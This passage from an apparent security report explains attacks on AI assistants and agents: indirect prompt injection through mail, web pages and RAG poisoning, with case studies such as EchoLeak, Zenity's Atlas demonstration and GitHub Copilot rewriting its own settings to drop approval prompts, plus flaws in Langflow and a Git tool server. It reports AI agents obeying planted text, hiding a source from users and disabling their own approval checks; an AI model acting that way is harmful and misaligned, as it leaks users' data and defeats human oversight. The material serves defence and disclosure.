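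Benefit is also an imperfect test, because a resentful employee who gets a shared assistant to delete a project gains nothing but has still attacked the assistant directly. It is more exact to ask whose purpose the instruction serves and whether that person already had the authority the assistant used. The answers also determine which defence can work. Restricting the assistant to its user's permissions would stop the temporary worker but not Reprompt, because the Reprompt attacker wanted exactly the victim's permissions.

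How the text arrived still matters to whoever has to fix the product. Varonis advises developers to treat prompts supplied by a link as untrusted and to keep safeguards active through repeated and follow-up requests. In its advice on CoSnitch, United Nations University tells users to read a pre-filled prompt before it runs, where they can. CoSnitch ran without anyone pressing send, so users could follow that advice only if the product paused before running the prompt.

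### Permissions and checks outside the model

The specific remedy for attacks by a user is to apply David C's rule on privileges, so that the assistant acts with that user's own permissions. Ordinary software should take the user's identity from the login and attach it to every tool call. The repository would then reject the temporary worker's request even if the assistant accepted the story about the sick engineer. On a public website, a visitor who has not logged in would get only what the company shows to everyone. OWASP recommends that testers treat the model itself as an untrusted user.

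Some tasks require authority that the user lacks. Customers cannot normally issue their own refunds, for example, but a service agent that could not issue them either would be of limited use. The back end (the software and records behind the tools) therefore has to verify each claim on which the agent's extra authority depends. For a refund from Varda, it should use its own records, rather than the conversation, to confirm that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer and that the customer has cancelled it, and to limit the refund to what the customer paid and has not already got back.

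These checks take work, particularly when another company holds the payment records. Some claims also can't be checked against any record. If a customer says a vase arrived broken, the firm has to rely on a refund cap or a member of staff.

Akamai also recommends software that detects suspicious questions while the assistant is running, and it sells such a product. That could catch a clumsy attacker, but honest customers also ask what a chatbot can do and when it gives refunds, so a filter strict enough to stop all reconnaissance would block them too. If the booking tool looks up the payment, anyone can be allowed to ask those questions.

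## Indirect prompt injection through retrieved content

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will read while working for another user, who becomes the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when most research assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

Researchers tested indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions on a test page where a visitor would not see them. In one test, the goal was to extract the user's real name, as a government might want to do with a journalist. The researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked whether the user had any plans, moved on to the user's work and eventually offered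 a link with the user's name encoded in it. The hidden instructions set the goal and warned against raising suspicion but gave no advice on how to persuade anyone.

Bing Chat ended conversations when users typed jailbreaks, but it obeyed similar text from web pages. Microsoft evidently filtered user messages more strictly than retrieved pages.

Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. An attacker who uses the chat box, by contrast, has to attack each system in turn.

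### From planted text to effect

Suppose an outsider wants the supplier contracts of the fictional firm with the office assistant.

1. **Planting.** The outsider emails an employee what looks like a guide to claiming travel expenses. One paragraph describes a checking procedure in which supplier contracts go to an outside address.
2. **Retrieval.** Nine days later, the employee asks the assistant how to claim for a train ticket. The software searches the mailbox and the shared files, and copies the email into the context window next to the firm's real expenses policy.
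3. **Interpretation.** The model treats the paragraph as part of the procedure that the employee asked about.
4. **Tool call.** The model outputs a call to search the shared files for contracts, then a call to send them.
5. **Effect.** The mail tool server sends the contracts from the employee's address. The employee receives a correct answer about train tickets.

The attack can fail at any of these stages. To take invented numbers, if half of such emails get past the spam filter, the search retrieves one in five of those, and the model obeys one in ten of those it reads, then one email in a hundred succeeds. Published success rates often cover only some of the stages. For example, The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) notes that the tests of one email attack began with the message already in an inbox that the agent reads.

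### The channels

| Channel | Who can plant text there | What brings it into the context window |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone with a website, or with an account on one that publishes comments | A web search, or a question about the page |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A question about mail, or automatic processing of new messages |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | A question about the day's appointments |
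| Shared documents | Colleagues, clients and guests who can edit or upload | A file search |
| Support tickets and bug reports | Customers or, for a public software project, anyone | An agent working through the queue |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the data that the tool returns | A tool call made for any purpose |
| Images and audio | Whoever supplies the file | A model that accepts pictures or sound |

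Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive methods, in which the attacker leaves text in a public place and waits for a search to find it, from active methods, in which the attacker sends the text to the victim. Active methods suit an attacker targeting a particular firm. In a passive attack, the attacker may first need to raise a page's search ranking, as spammers already do.

In another variant that Greshake and colleagues describe, a short first instruction makes the model fetch a longer text from somewhere else, so the attacker can use a channel that has no room for a long message. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, warns that even a plain text file can carry an injection. Images and audio are a further problem for defenders because software that checks only text will not examine instructions in those formats.

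A model can also receive text that a person cannot see. A web page or document contains more text than a screen displays, and the software that extracts the text for a model may keep all of it. An employee who opens the page to check it may therefore see nothing wrong. A developer can reduce this gap by passing the model only what a reader would see, or by letting the user inspect what the model received.

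Attackers often do not need to hide the text, though. People ask for a summary of a forty-page document because they do not want to read it, so they will probably miss an instruction on page 31 even if it is in ordinary black type.

### Writing a document that the search will select

A planted document in a large collection does nothing until the software retrieves it, which usually depends on similarity search. The software divides each document into passages. An embedding model then converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares it with each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

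cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths so that only direction counts. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software copies only the few highest-scoring passages into the context window.

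This formula does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. An attacker who can guess an employee's question can write a passage that scores well, most simply by covering the subject in the words the employee would use. The firm's genuine policy may score lower than the attacker's passage, since legal departments rarely use the wording that employees use in their questions.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) turned this weakness into a systematic attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers questions from retrieved documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then looks for a small set of texts that will make the system give that answer. Each text must score highly enough for the software to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to give the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* treats the search for such texts as an optimisation problem and solves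 it both for an attacker who can inspect the system's internals and for one who cannot. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions of texts, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and the defences tested against it were insufficient.

The proportion of planted texts, five among millions, matters little because these texts compete only with the few passages close to the chosen question. If the software retrieves five passages and the attacker's five score highest, the model receives only the attacker's passages.

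*PoisonedRAG* claims to be the first attack to corrupt a knowledge database in this way. *RevPRAG* (2024), which tries to detect poisoned answers from activity inside the model, lists a related 2023 method that altered individual tokens in planted texts to make them more similar to a set of sample questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets.

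In all these experiments, the attacker could choose the question in advance. An outsider who emails a company does not know what its employees will ask next week. An attacker also has to get the text into the collection. That could be hard with a curated medical database, but with an email assistant anyone can do it by sending a message.

### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI uses two terms from ordinary software security to analyse attacks on agents. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the system, and a sink is an action that becomes harmful when the system has been influenced. The office assistant's sources include the mailbox and the tickets that customers write. Its sinks include sending mail and editing code. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink, so a developer can look for such paths without first thinking of a particular malicious email.

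For data theft, the combination has a well-known name. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

The office assistant's mail connection is enough on its own, because it lets the assistant read confidential messages, receive strangers' messages and send messages anywhere. Willison gives the example of a tool server for GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. The server could read private repositories as well as public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could then publish proposed code changes that included the private material.

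Removing the third element, the ability to send data out, is difficult because a web address can itself carry data. Any feature that requests an outside address, even to load a picture, can therefore send information to whoever runs that server. Willison lists leaks of this general kind in more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, which left the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before. Someone who combines tool servers from several suppliers has no vendor to block these routes for them.

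The trifecta was meant to describe data theft, not every attack. An email can get the office assistant to insert a flaw into the firm's code even if the assistant can't read private data or send data out. In that case, the useful question is the broader one about sources and sinks.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal websites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in the record reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

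*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack as developed by Aim Labs, which found the vulnerability. The first difficulty was getting Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used or what the victim would ask, so it wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different staff matter, such as leave or onboarding. If Copilot split the email into passages, each section gave the email another chance to match a question. In Aim Labs' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

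Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to block injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs wrote an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The classifier did not block the email, and the model carried out the instructions.

The email contained instructions to add the most sensitive information in Copilot's context window to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send mail, so the attacker had to get the data out through Copilot's answer. A second safeguard removed links to outside websites from answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used, so a link written the other way got through. At this point the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

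Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which browsers load without a click. The same gap in the filter let the image address through, but a third safeguard, the content security policy on Copilot's page, blocked the image. The policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not among them.

The policy allowed many of Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. Aim Labs then found a service in Microsoft's chat program, Teams, that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the employee's data in the address.

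Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, and seeing the email listed might have alerted the employee. But the email included a request never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources.

The attack could reach anything in the context window, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the question, but not the whole mailbox. The employee also had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. "Zero-click" means only that the victim did not have to open the message or follow a link.

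According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft added options to exclude outside communications from some answers. Reddy and Gujral worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack, so their account of the changes is second-hand.

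The link filter and the list of domains were ordinary software with specific gaps that Microsoft could close. The classifier is harder to repair, because a request to a colleague and a request to an assistant can have identical wording. Keeping strangers' mail out of answers about internal projects would be a more thorough remedy. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would then fail by design, though employees could no longer get a single answer that draws on both.

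Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. Willison (2025) considered it less novel, describing it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close precedent in Copilot itself, a weakness found in February 2024 that Microsoft fixed that July. A malicious email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put the results into a link. The victim had to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove this step.

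### Injections that look like office work

Blunt commands work less often than they did in 2022. The Hacker News reports that blunt commands to save a false memory and not mention it mostly failed against recent agents.

OpenAI's example of a newer attack, the friendly email about restructuring, makes a harmful request look like part of a routine piece of work by listing it among harmless jobs. It does not tell the assistant to ignore anything. The email refers to a meeting the previous Thursday and asks the assistant to finish the descriptions of open analyst roles, check budgets with the finance department, and find an employee's name and address in another email. Further down, it describes an outside destination as a compliance system and invites the assistant to submit the employee's details there.

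The user's request also helped the attacker. In OpenAI's test, the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source that could supply information about a new employee process. The malicious email offered such information. The 50% success rate applies only to that request, and OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. The rate is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed if a user only asked when Thursday's meeting starts. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses to pass on the data.

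A filter could recognise this email as an attack only if it could check whether Thursday's meeting took place and who runs the compliance system. An employee might already know both, and the assistant could sometimes look for the meeting in the calendar.

### Agents in the browser

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, and fills in forms for the user. It often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to mail, shops and messaging services, which gives a hostile page many possible ways to cause harm through the agent.

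The same-origin policy in browsers normally stops one website from interfering with another, so a gardening page cannot read the webmail in the next tab. An agent that can read and click in both tabs provides a way around this policy, because the gardening page can influence the agent and the agent can open the mail.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that they asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. Instructions hidden on the page directed Atlas to WhatsApp, where the user was logged in, and it sent the same message to every contact. The message invited them to sign up too, so the attack could spread to their browsers.

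The researchers combined the hidden instructions with the user's actual task, which made the two harder to tell apart. They also told the agent that it was in a test environment and that the WhatsApp contacts were fake. WhatsApp worked correctly throughout, since the messages came from a logged-in account.

Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January. OpenAI replied that prompt injection was an active area of research, that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and that the same protections now covered its browsing features. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, OpenAI had announced a few weeks before the conference that it was retiring Atlas.

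In a separate experiment, OpenAI's safeguards did stop Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon directly. The researchers got around this block by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did so.

Zenity also tested browsers and extensions from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and found more than 20 problems in all. A malicious calendar invitation to Perplexity's Comet browser let the researchers take over a whole computer, because Comet could write to local files. Perplexity has fixed that flaw. In Chrome, the researchers got Google's Gemini to delete cloud servers, an attack that works without sending any data out. According to SC Media, only Google fixed everything Zenity reported to it, while the other companies said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing.

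The two reports disagree about which product did best. Gulf News says Atlas had the strongest protections of the tools tested, while SC Media says only Chrome with Gemini did well. A stage demonstration can show that an attack is possible, but it is a poor basis for ranking the products.

Attackers can also hijack a browser agent without injecting any text of their own. In July 2026, Manifold Security described a weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the extension had nine built-in tasks that started with a click, but it did not check whether the user had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could forge one and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on a mode that let Claude act without asking, this happened silently. Training Claude to distrust web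 pages would not have helped, because Anthropic had written the instruction it followed.

### When only the answer changes

An employee asks the office's AI assistant to compare three paper suppliers. One supplier's website contains an instruction for AI systems to rank that supplier first, and the assistant does so. Its only tool call is to read a page that the employee wanted it to read.

This is an injection, because the supplier had no authority to set the ranking. Microsoft agrees that an injection has occurred when a model follows such text, but counts it as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action. Microsoft reasons that developers put text into a context window to influence the output. A security team that treated every influence as a flaw would have to investigate every search result.

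The supplier could get the same ranking without an injection by lying about its prices. A model that ignored all instructions on web pages would be safe from the injection but would still be misled by the false prices, which need to be checked against another source. The employee could not tell from the answer alone which method the supplier had used.

Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results and to slant its answers towards a user's political views. They also considered attacks that hide particular sources. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the user may not know that the hidden source exists.

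Companies already try to influence assistants in this way. Microsoft's security researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different prompts that 31 companies were using to try to make assistants favour them. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. They used buttons labelled as a way to summarise a page with AI. As in Reprompt, the link behind the button contained a prompt, which combined the request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The technique's success varied by assistant and over time.

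These prompts aimed to change the assistant's memory, which could bias later answers too. But the researchers worried most about what people would do with the advice. They imagine a finance director who signs a contract worth millions after a biased comparison of suppliers. No limit on the assistant's tools would prevent this harm, because the director signs the contract. The director would have to compare the suppliers some other way before signing.

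## Software flaws in AI applications and tool servers

An office assistant consists mostly of ordinary software: the application that runs the loop, the tool servers, and the page that displays the answers. Programmers make the same mistakes in this software as in any other.

### A test for telling a flaw from an injection

A vulnerability is a software flaw if it would remain after a developer replaced the model with a fixed program that carries out the user's request the same way every time and never follows instructions in the content it handles. If the replacement would remove the vulnerability, the attack was a prompt injection.

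Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, had a software flaw (CVE-2026-33017) that could let outsiders run code on a Langflow server without logging in, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Changing the models on the server would not have fixed it.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, researchers at Capsule Security found that text submitted through a SharePoint form could override an agent's instructions and make it send data to an attacker's server, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. A fixed program that copied each submission into a list would have copied the malicious text without following any instructions in it. Microsoft published the vulnerability as CVE-2026-21520 on 22 January 2026. Its entry in the CVE catalogue, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure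 Vulnerability* (2026), gives it 7.5 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, CVSS, and lists an official fix. Microsoft also rated it "Critical" on its own scale and knew of no exploitation, according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026).

SearchLeak, the one-click attack that Varonis demonstrated on Copilot's enterprise search, needed both an injection and software flaws. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes three parts. A link supplied a prompt that told Copilot to search the victim's data. Copilot's answer included an image with the stolen data in its address, and a timing error let the browser load the image while the answer was still arriving. Bing's image search then fetched that address, which got around the page's list of permitted domains.

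If a program with fixed behavior replaced Copilot, the timing error and the weakness in Bing would remain, but nothing would put a victim's mail into an image address. Microsoft could therefore have broken this chain by repairing any one part. It fixed the problem, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of real attacks.

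### Model output passed on unchecked

Applications often pass a model's output to another program, such as a database, a browser or a shell (which runs typed commands). That output depends on everything in the context window, including text from strangers, but careless developers treat it as trusted input.

If the office assistant names a saved attachment and the application pastes that name into a shell command, a crafted name could end the intended command and start another, just as a username can in SQL injection. The fixes are also similar. The application can pass the name as a separate argument to the program the command runs, use a parameterised query for a database, and convert any characters that a browser would treat as page code into harmless text.

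These repairs work when the model supplies only a value. Coding and data-analysis agents write whole commands and queries, so the developer has no fixed template to protect. The developer instead has to limit what those can reach, for example with a sandbox or a database account that can read two tables and change nothing.

Langflow's built-in assistant had a flaw of this kind. In October 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed that someone with a low-privileged account could make the assistant produce code that ran operating system commands on the server. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists the flaw, CVE-2026-110193, with a score of 8.8.

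Researchers at Salt Labs found a related problem in Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus detected a hidden instruction in their first email and warned the user. The researchers then sent harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on a server, apparently while trying to decode and display it, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, and says it has been fixed. TechRadar gives no CVE number or severity score.

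For Manus, the result of the replacement test depends on the fixed program used for comparison. A program that only displayed mail would have been safe, but one that decoded unfamiliar text by running it would have had the same flaw. The experiment showed that a stranger's email could become running code, but it ran only a harmless statement, so it did not establish what malicious code could have reached. A warning system like this one has to finish its check before anything runs.

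### Tool servers that accept unsafe arguments

A tool server receives its inputs, or arguments, from a model. If the server accepts them without checking that they are safe, anyone who can influence the model can get it to send dangerous arguments.

Anthropic maintains an official tool server for Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. In Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, the security company describes three flaws:

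- CVE-2025-68145: a user could configure the server to work in only one repository, but the server never compared the requested path with that setting.
- CVE-2025-68143: the server could turn any folder on the computer into a repository, which made its files available to the other Git tools.
- CVE-2025-68144: the server passed some arguments straight to Git, which could mistake them for command options and overwrite a file.

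All three flaws pass the replacement test, because the server would have accepted the same arguments from any program. An attacker could use them to delete files or copy private files into the model's context window. Cyata says the flaws worked in any configuration, but running code also required a second tool that could write files, which Cyata says most setups had at the time.

The standard fix is for the server to check every argument itself. For a path, it should follow any shortcuts to other folders to find the real location, then confirm that this location is inside the permitted folder. To fix CVE-2025-68144, the developers made the server reject arguments that look like options and confirm that the rest refer to something in the repository's history, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).

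Cyata first reported the path problem on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day. Its second report, in July, showed file overwriting and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case that month, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December. The Hacker News (2026) covered the flaws in January and gave CVE-2025-68144 a score of 8.1 under CVSS version 3 and 6.4 under version 4. Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists 7.1 and 6.3. The sources also differ on whether the fix arrived in version 2025.12.17 or 2025.12.18, so 2025.12.18 or newer is the safer choice.

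### Services exposed without authentication

Developers often build AI tools to run on their own computers, where a login page is a nuisance. These tools become dangerous when someone puts them on a server that others can reach. Until version 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, Langflow by default logged every visitor in as an administrator. A note in its code warned that this setting was only for development.

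The usual fix is to require a login by default, check on every request that the user is allowed to access the specific item requested, and keep the service off the public internet unless outsiders need it.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. As of 30 October 2026, it contained six Langflow flaws, according to The Hacker News. Langflow has been in the catalogue since at least May 2025, when CISA added CVE-2025-3248 (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). This flaw had a severity score of 9.8 and let an outsider run code through Langflow's code-checking feature. The developers fixed it in version 1.3.0.

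While studying that fix, Aviral Srivastava found the same kind of mistake in another part of Langflow. The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, affects versions up to 1.8.2. Langflow's advisory became widely visible on 17 March 2026, and the security company Sysdig saw the first attacks within 20 hours, before anyone had published working attack code. The attackers took keys and credentials that gave access to connected databases. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue eight days after the advisory, so a firm that waited for the listing before patching would have acted after the attacks began.

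CISA added three more Langflow flaws over the following months:

- On 21 May, it added CVE-2025-34291, which could let an attacker take over accounts and run code. VPNCentral's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* calls it critical and says it affects versions up to 1.6.9.
- On 7 July, it added CVE-2026-55255. Users who had logged in could run other people's agents because Langflow did not check who owned them. Version 1.9.2 fixed this, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026).
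- On 5 August, it added CVE-2026-9198, which let outsiders run code on a default installation. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) gives a score of 9.8 and says version 1.10.1 had fixed it in July.

On 1 September, Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768. At the end of October, CVE-2026-9198 was still the newest Langflow entry in CISA's catalogue. A listing in the catalogue is strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they haven't.

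IBM's October bulletin added two flaws with scores of 9.8, CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186, that attackers can exploit without an account. Neither was in the catalogue on 30 October. Only version 1.13.0 fixes them, and IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 and still has both flaws, so a recent release date does not show that a server is safe.

### Requests forged from inside the network

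The fictional firm's ticket database might accept connections only from inside the firm's network, so an outsider cannot reach it directly. But the office assistant may have a web-page fetching tool that runs inside that network. If the tool fetches any address it receives, the outsider can supply the database's internal address, and the database will accept the connection because it comes from inside the network. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

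A tool that fetches URLs should refuse internal addresses or, better, fetch only from a list of permitted destinations. It has to check the address it finally connects to, because a harmless-looking address can redirect to an internal one. Internal systems should require a login even from machines on their own network.

Attackers can bypass a list of permitted destinations if it includes a service that fetches other addresses on request. That service was Bing in SearchLeak and Teams in EchoLeak.

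### Settings that the agent can rewrite

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, normally asked the developer to approve commands before it ran them. But it could create and change files in the developer's project without approval, and it saved those changes immediately. One of those files held Copilot's own settings, including an experimental setting that turned off all approval requests.

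Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, an account by one of the researchers who found the flaw, describes this sequence:

1. The developer asks Copilot to work on material that contains an attacker's instructions, such as a source file or a web page.
2. Copilot follows the instructions and changes the setting.
3. The change takes effect at once, and Copilot stops asking for approval.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

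A misled model could remove the approval step that was meant to protect the developer from it. The demonstration opened a calculator to show, harmlessly, that an attacker could run other programs too.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it, and at least one other researcher had reported it. Microsoft published it as CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August and released a fix. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a score of 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected until update 17.14.12. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and considered exploitation less likely. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) records no known attacks.

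The fix is to keep security settings where the agent cannot write, or to require a person's approval for any change to them. Protecting one setting is not enough. Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also change files that define automatic tasks or add tool servers, and warned that one coding agent could rewrite the settings of another in the same project.

Approval still depends on a person paying attention. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot Chat against injected instructions and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, though he could still trick it reliably. According to The Stack, he expects better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but says people must monitor the models' actions carefully for now.

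Even a correct check can fail if something changes between the check and the action. In February 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw of this type in Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2026-21523. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) gives it a score of 8.0 and records no exploitation. The usual fix is to make the check and the action a single step.

### What an injection adds to an old flaw

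Many software flaws are hard for an outsider to exploit because the attacker might need an account on the machine or might have to persuade someone to type a strange command. An assistant that reads text from strangers and calls tools can remove that obstacle by passing the attacker's input to the flawed software.

| Flaw | What an attacker would need without injection | What the injection supplies |
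|---|---|---|
| Git server's unchecked arguments | A way to call a server that usually runs on the victim's computer | The model calls it with arguments the attacker chose |
| Copilot's writable settings | Permission to change files in the developer's project | Copilot changes the file |
| SearchLeak's image loading | The victim's private data, ready to put in an address | Copilot finds the data and puts it there |

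This makes some severity ratings easy to misread. Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-53773 lists the attack as "local". Under the CVSS rules, that can include an attack in which a victim opens malicious content on their own machine. The attacker can be anywhere, as long as Copilot reads the attacker's text. Teams that postpone fixing local flaws because outsiders cannot reach them should check whether an AI agent can reach them.

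The Next Web concludes from SearchLeak, EchoLeak and Reprompt that prompt injection makes old web flaws dangerous again. This is a fair description of those attacks, but the Langflow cases show that old flaws can be dangerous even when the attack doesn't involve a model.

A software flaw can also make a prompt injection possible. In June 2026, Sysdig watched an attacker use CVE-2026-55255, a missing ownership check, to run other people's Langflow agents and prompt them to reveal their stored keys. On a server with one owner, the attacker could have got the same keys through CVE-2026-33017. But on a shared service that isolates each customer's code, CVE-2026-55255 could let one customer attack another, because the platform itself ran the victim's agent with the victim's credentials.

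Chu argues, with a sketch of a proof, that a defence in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a prompt filter does not protect against the Langflow flaws, which let anyone who connects to the server run code on it.

### Should a successful injection get a CVE number?

Capsule called Microsoft's decision to give the Copilot Studio problem a CVE number "highly unusual", according to Claw Times. Capsule had found a similar problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Text in a public sales enquiry form could take over an agent and make it retrieve customer records. That problem did not receive a CVE number, even though CSO's report describes it as critical.

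Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, so it gave numbered records to EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Copilot Studio problem. A numbered record gives everyone a common name for the problem and lets customers check whether anyone attacked them before the fix. This helps even when the vendor repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install. After Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, ThaiCERT still advised administrators to look for suspicious search links and unusual connections.

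The main objection to giving each successful prompt injection a CVE number is that a number identifies one weakness, while susceptibility to injected instructions is common to current language models. A new successful wording exploits that shared weakness, not a new flaw in the product. If every such wording received a number, the catalogue would fill with near-duplicates, and customers who saw a record marked as fixed could wrongly conclude that the product now resists injection.

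Existing categories of software flaw fit prompt injection poorly. Microsoft filed the Copilot Studio problem under command injection, which means that software failed to neutralise special characters or words in a command, but a prompt injection can be written as an ordinary English request with no special characters to neutralise. Microsoft used the same category in August 2026 for CVE-2026-24301, another leak of information from Copilot, according to stack.watch's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

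CVSS severity scores don't account for how often a model follows injected instructions, so an attack that works once in twenty attempts can receive the same score as one that always works. People also disagree about the factors CVSS does include. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click a link.

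A workable compromise is to assign a CVE number to any specific route that a vendor can close, such as an unchecked argument, a setting the agent can rewrite or an unguarded way to send data out, but not to the model's general susceptibility. The Git server and GitHub Copilot flaws qualify, as does SearchLeak. The Copilot Studio flaw qualifies if Microsoft closed the route by which the data left, but not if it only made the agent better at refusing such requests. Microsoft's public record for CVE-2026-21520 lists a fix without describing it, so customers cannot tell which kind of fix they received.

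## Supply-chain attacks on models, packages and plug-ins

The fictional firm wrote very little of its office assistant. Other people made the model, the software libraries, the tool servers and the programmers' editor extensions. An attacker who tampers with one of these components before the firm installs it gains whatever authority the firm gives that component, often without having to fool the model.

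| Component | What a tampered copy can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Model file in a format that can hold code | Run any program that the user loading it could run | When software loads the file |
| Model weights, the numbers inside the file | Produce bad output in situations the attacker chose | When a matching input arrives, perhaps months later |
| Training data | Teach a new model the same kind of hidden behaviour | When that model meets a matching input |
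| Software package | Read files and credentials, and run programs | On installation, or when a program starts |
| Tool server | Put instructions into tool descriptions and results, and misuse the data it receives | When the host lists its tools, or on a tool call |
| Agent skill | Instruct the agent, and supply scripts for it to run | When the agent loads the skill |
| Editor extension | Read and change a programmer's files, and instruct a coding agent | When the editor starts, often after an automatic update |
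| Instruction file in a repository | Instruct any coding agent that works there | When the agent starts in that folder |

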